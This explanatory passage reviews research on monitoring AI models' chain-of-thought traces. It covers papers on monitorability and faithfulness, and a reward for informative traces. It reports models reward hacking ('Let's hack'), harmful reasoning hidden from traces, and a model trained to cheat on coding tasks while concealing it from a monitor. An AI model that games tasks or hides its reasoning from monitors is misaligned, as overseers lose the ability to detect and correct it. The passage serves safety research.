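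### Traces as a means of oversight

A trace that is a poor explanation may still help catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. They concede that traces are incomplete but recommend that developers use automated monitors to check them for signs of harmful intent.

They give two reasons why this could work. On difficult tasks, a model needs its trace as working memory, because it can't carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing down some intermediate results. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway. For instance, some models that exploited flaws in their tasks had written "Let's hack" in their traces.

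Barez and colleagues are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that traces help with communication and with monitoring for undesired behaviour. But they warn that traces can be unfaithful and call for causal tests that check explanations against a model's internals.

These positions are largely compatible because explanation and monitoring need different things from a trace. An explanation of why a candidate didn't get an interview fails if it leaves out the effect of the candidate's name. A monitor that looks for sabotage can miss that effect and still be useful if plans for sabotage usually appear in the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* makes a similar distinction and argues that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness and depend instead on how well an observer can identify particular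 properties of a model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read traces do far better than monitors that see only actions and outputs, and longer traces are easier to monitor.

The case for monitoring is strongest when a trace reveals something bad. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless-looking trace is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model may do the harmful reasoning in its hidden states. They also warn that training could make traces less informative, for instance if developers reward models for short or harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind and will publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models.

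Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured such a decline. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, and a judge's score for how complete and readable the traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA Diamond. They also tried to reverse this kind of damage by rewarding traces that are informative about the output:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{\bar{p}(y \mid x)}$$

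Here *x* is the prompt, *c* is the trace, and *y* is the output that followed it, which is *L* tokens long. The numerator is the probability of the output after its own trace, and the denominator is that output's average probability after all the traces sampled for the same prompt. A trace therefore gets a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in the trace. A monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After further training with the new reward and a limit on changes to the model's behaviour, the monitor caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the solutions that didn't cheat. The monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a control model with traces of about the same length, so the extra length explains little of the improvement.

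The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The reward also depends on differences between traces for the same prompt, so it has the same limitation as resampling. If a hint in the prompt made every run choose B, a trace that mentioned the hint would get no higher a reward than one that left it out.
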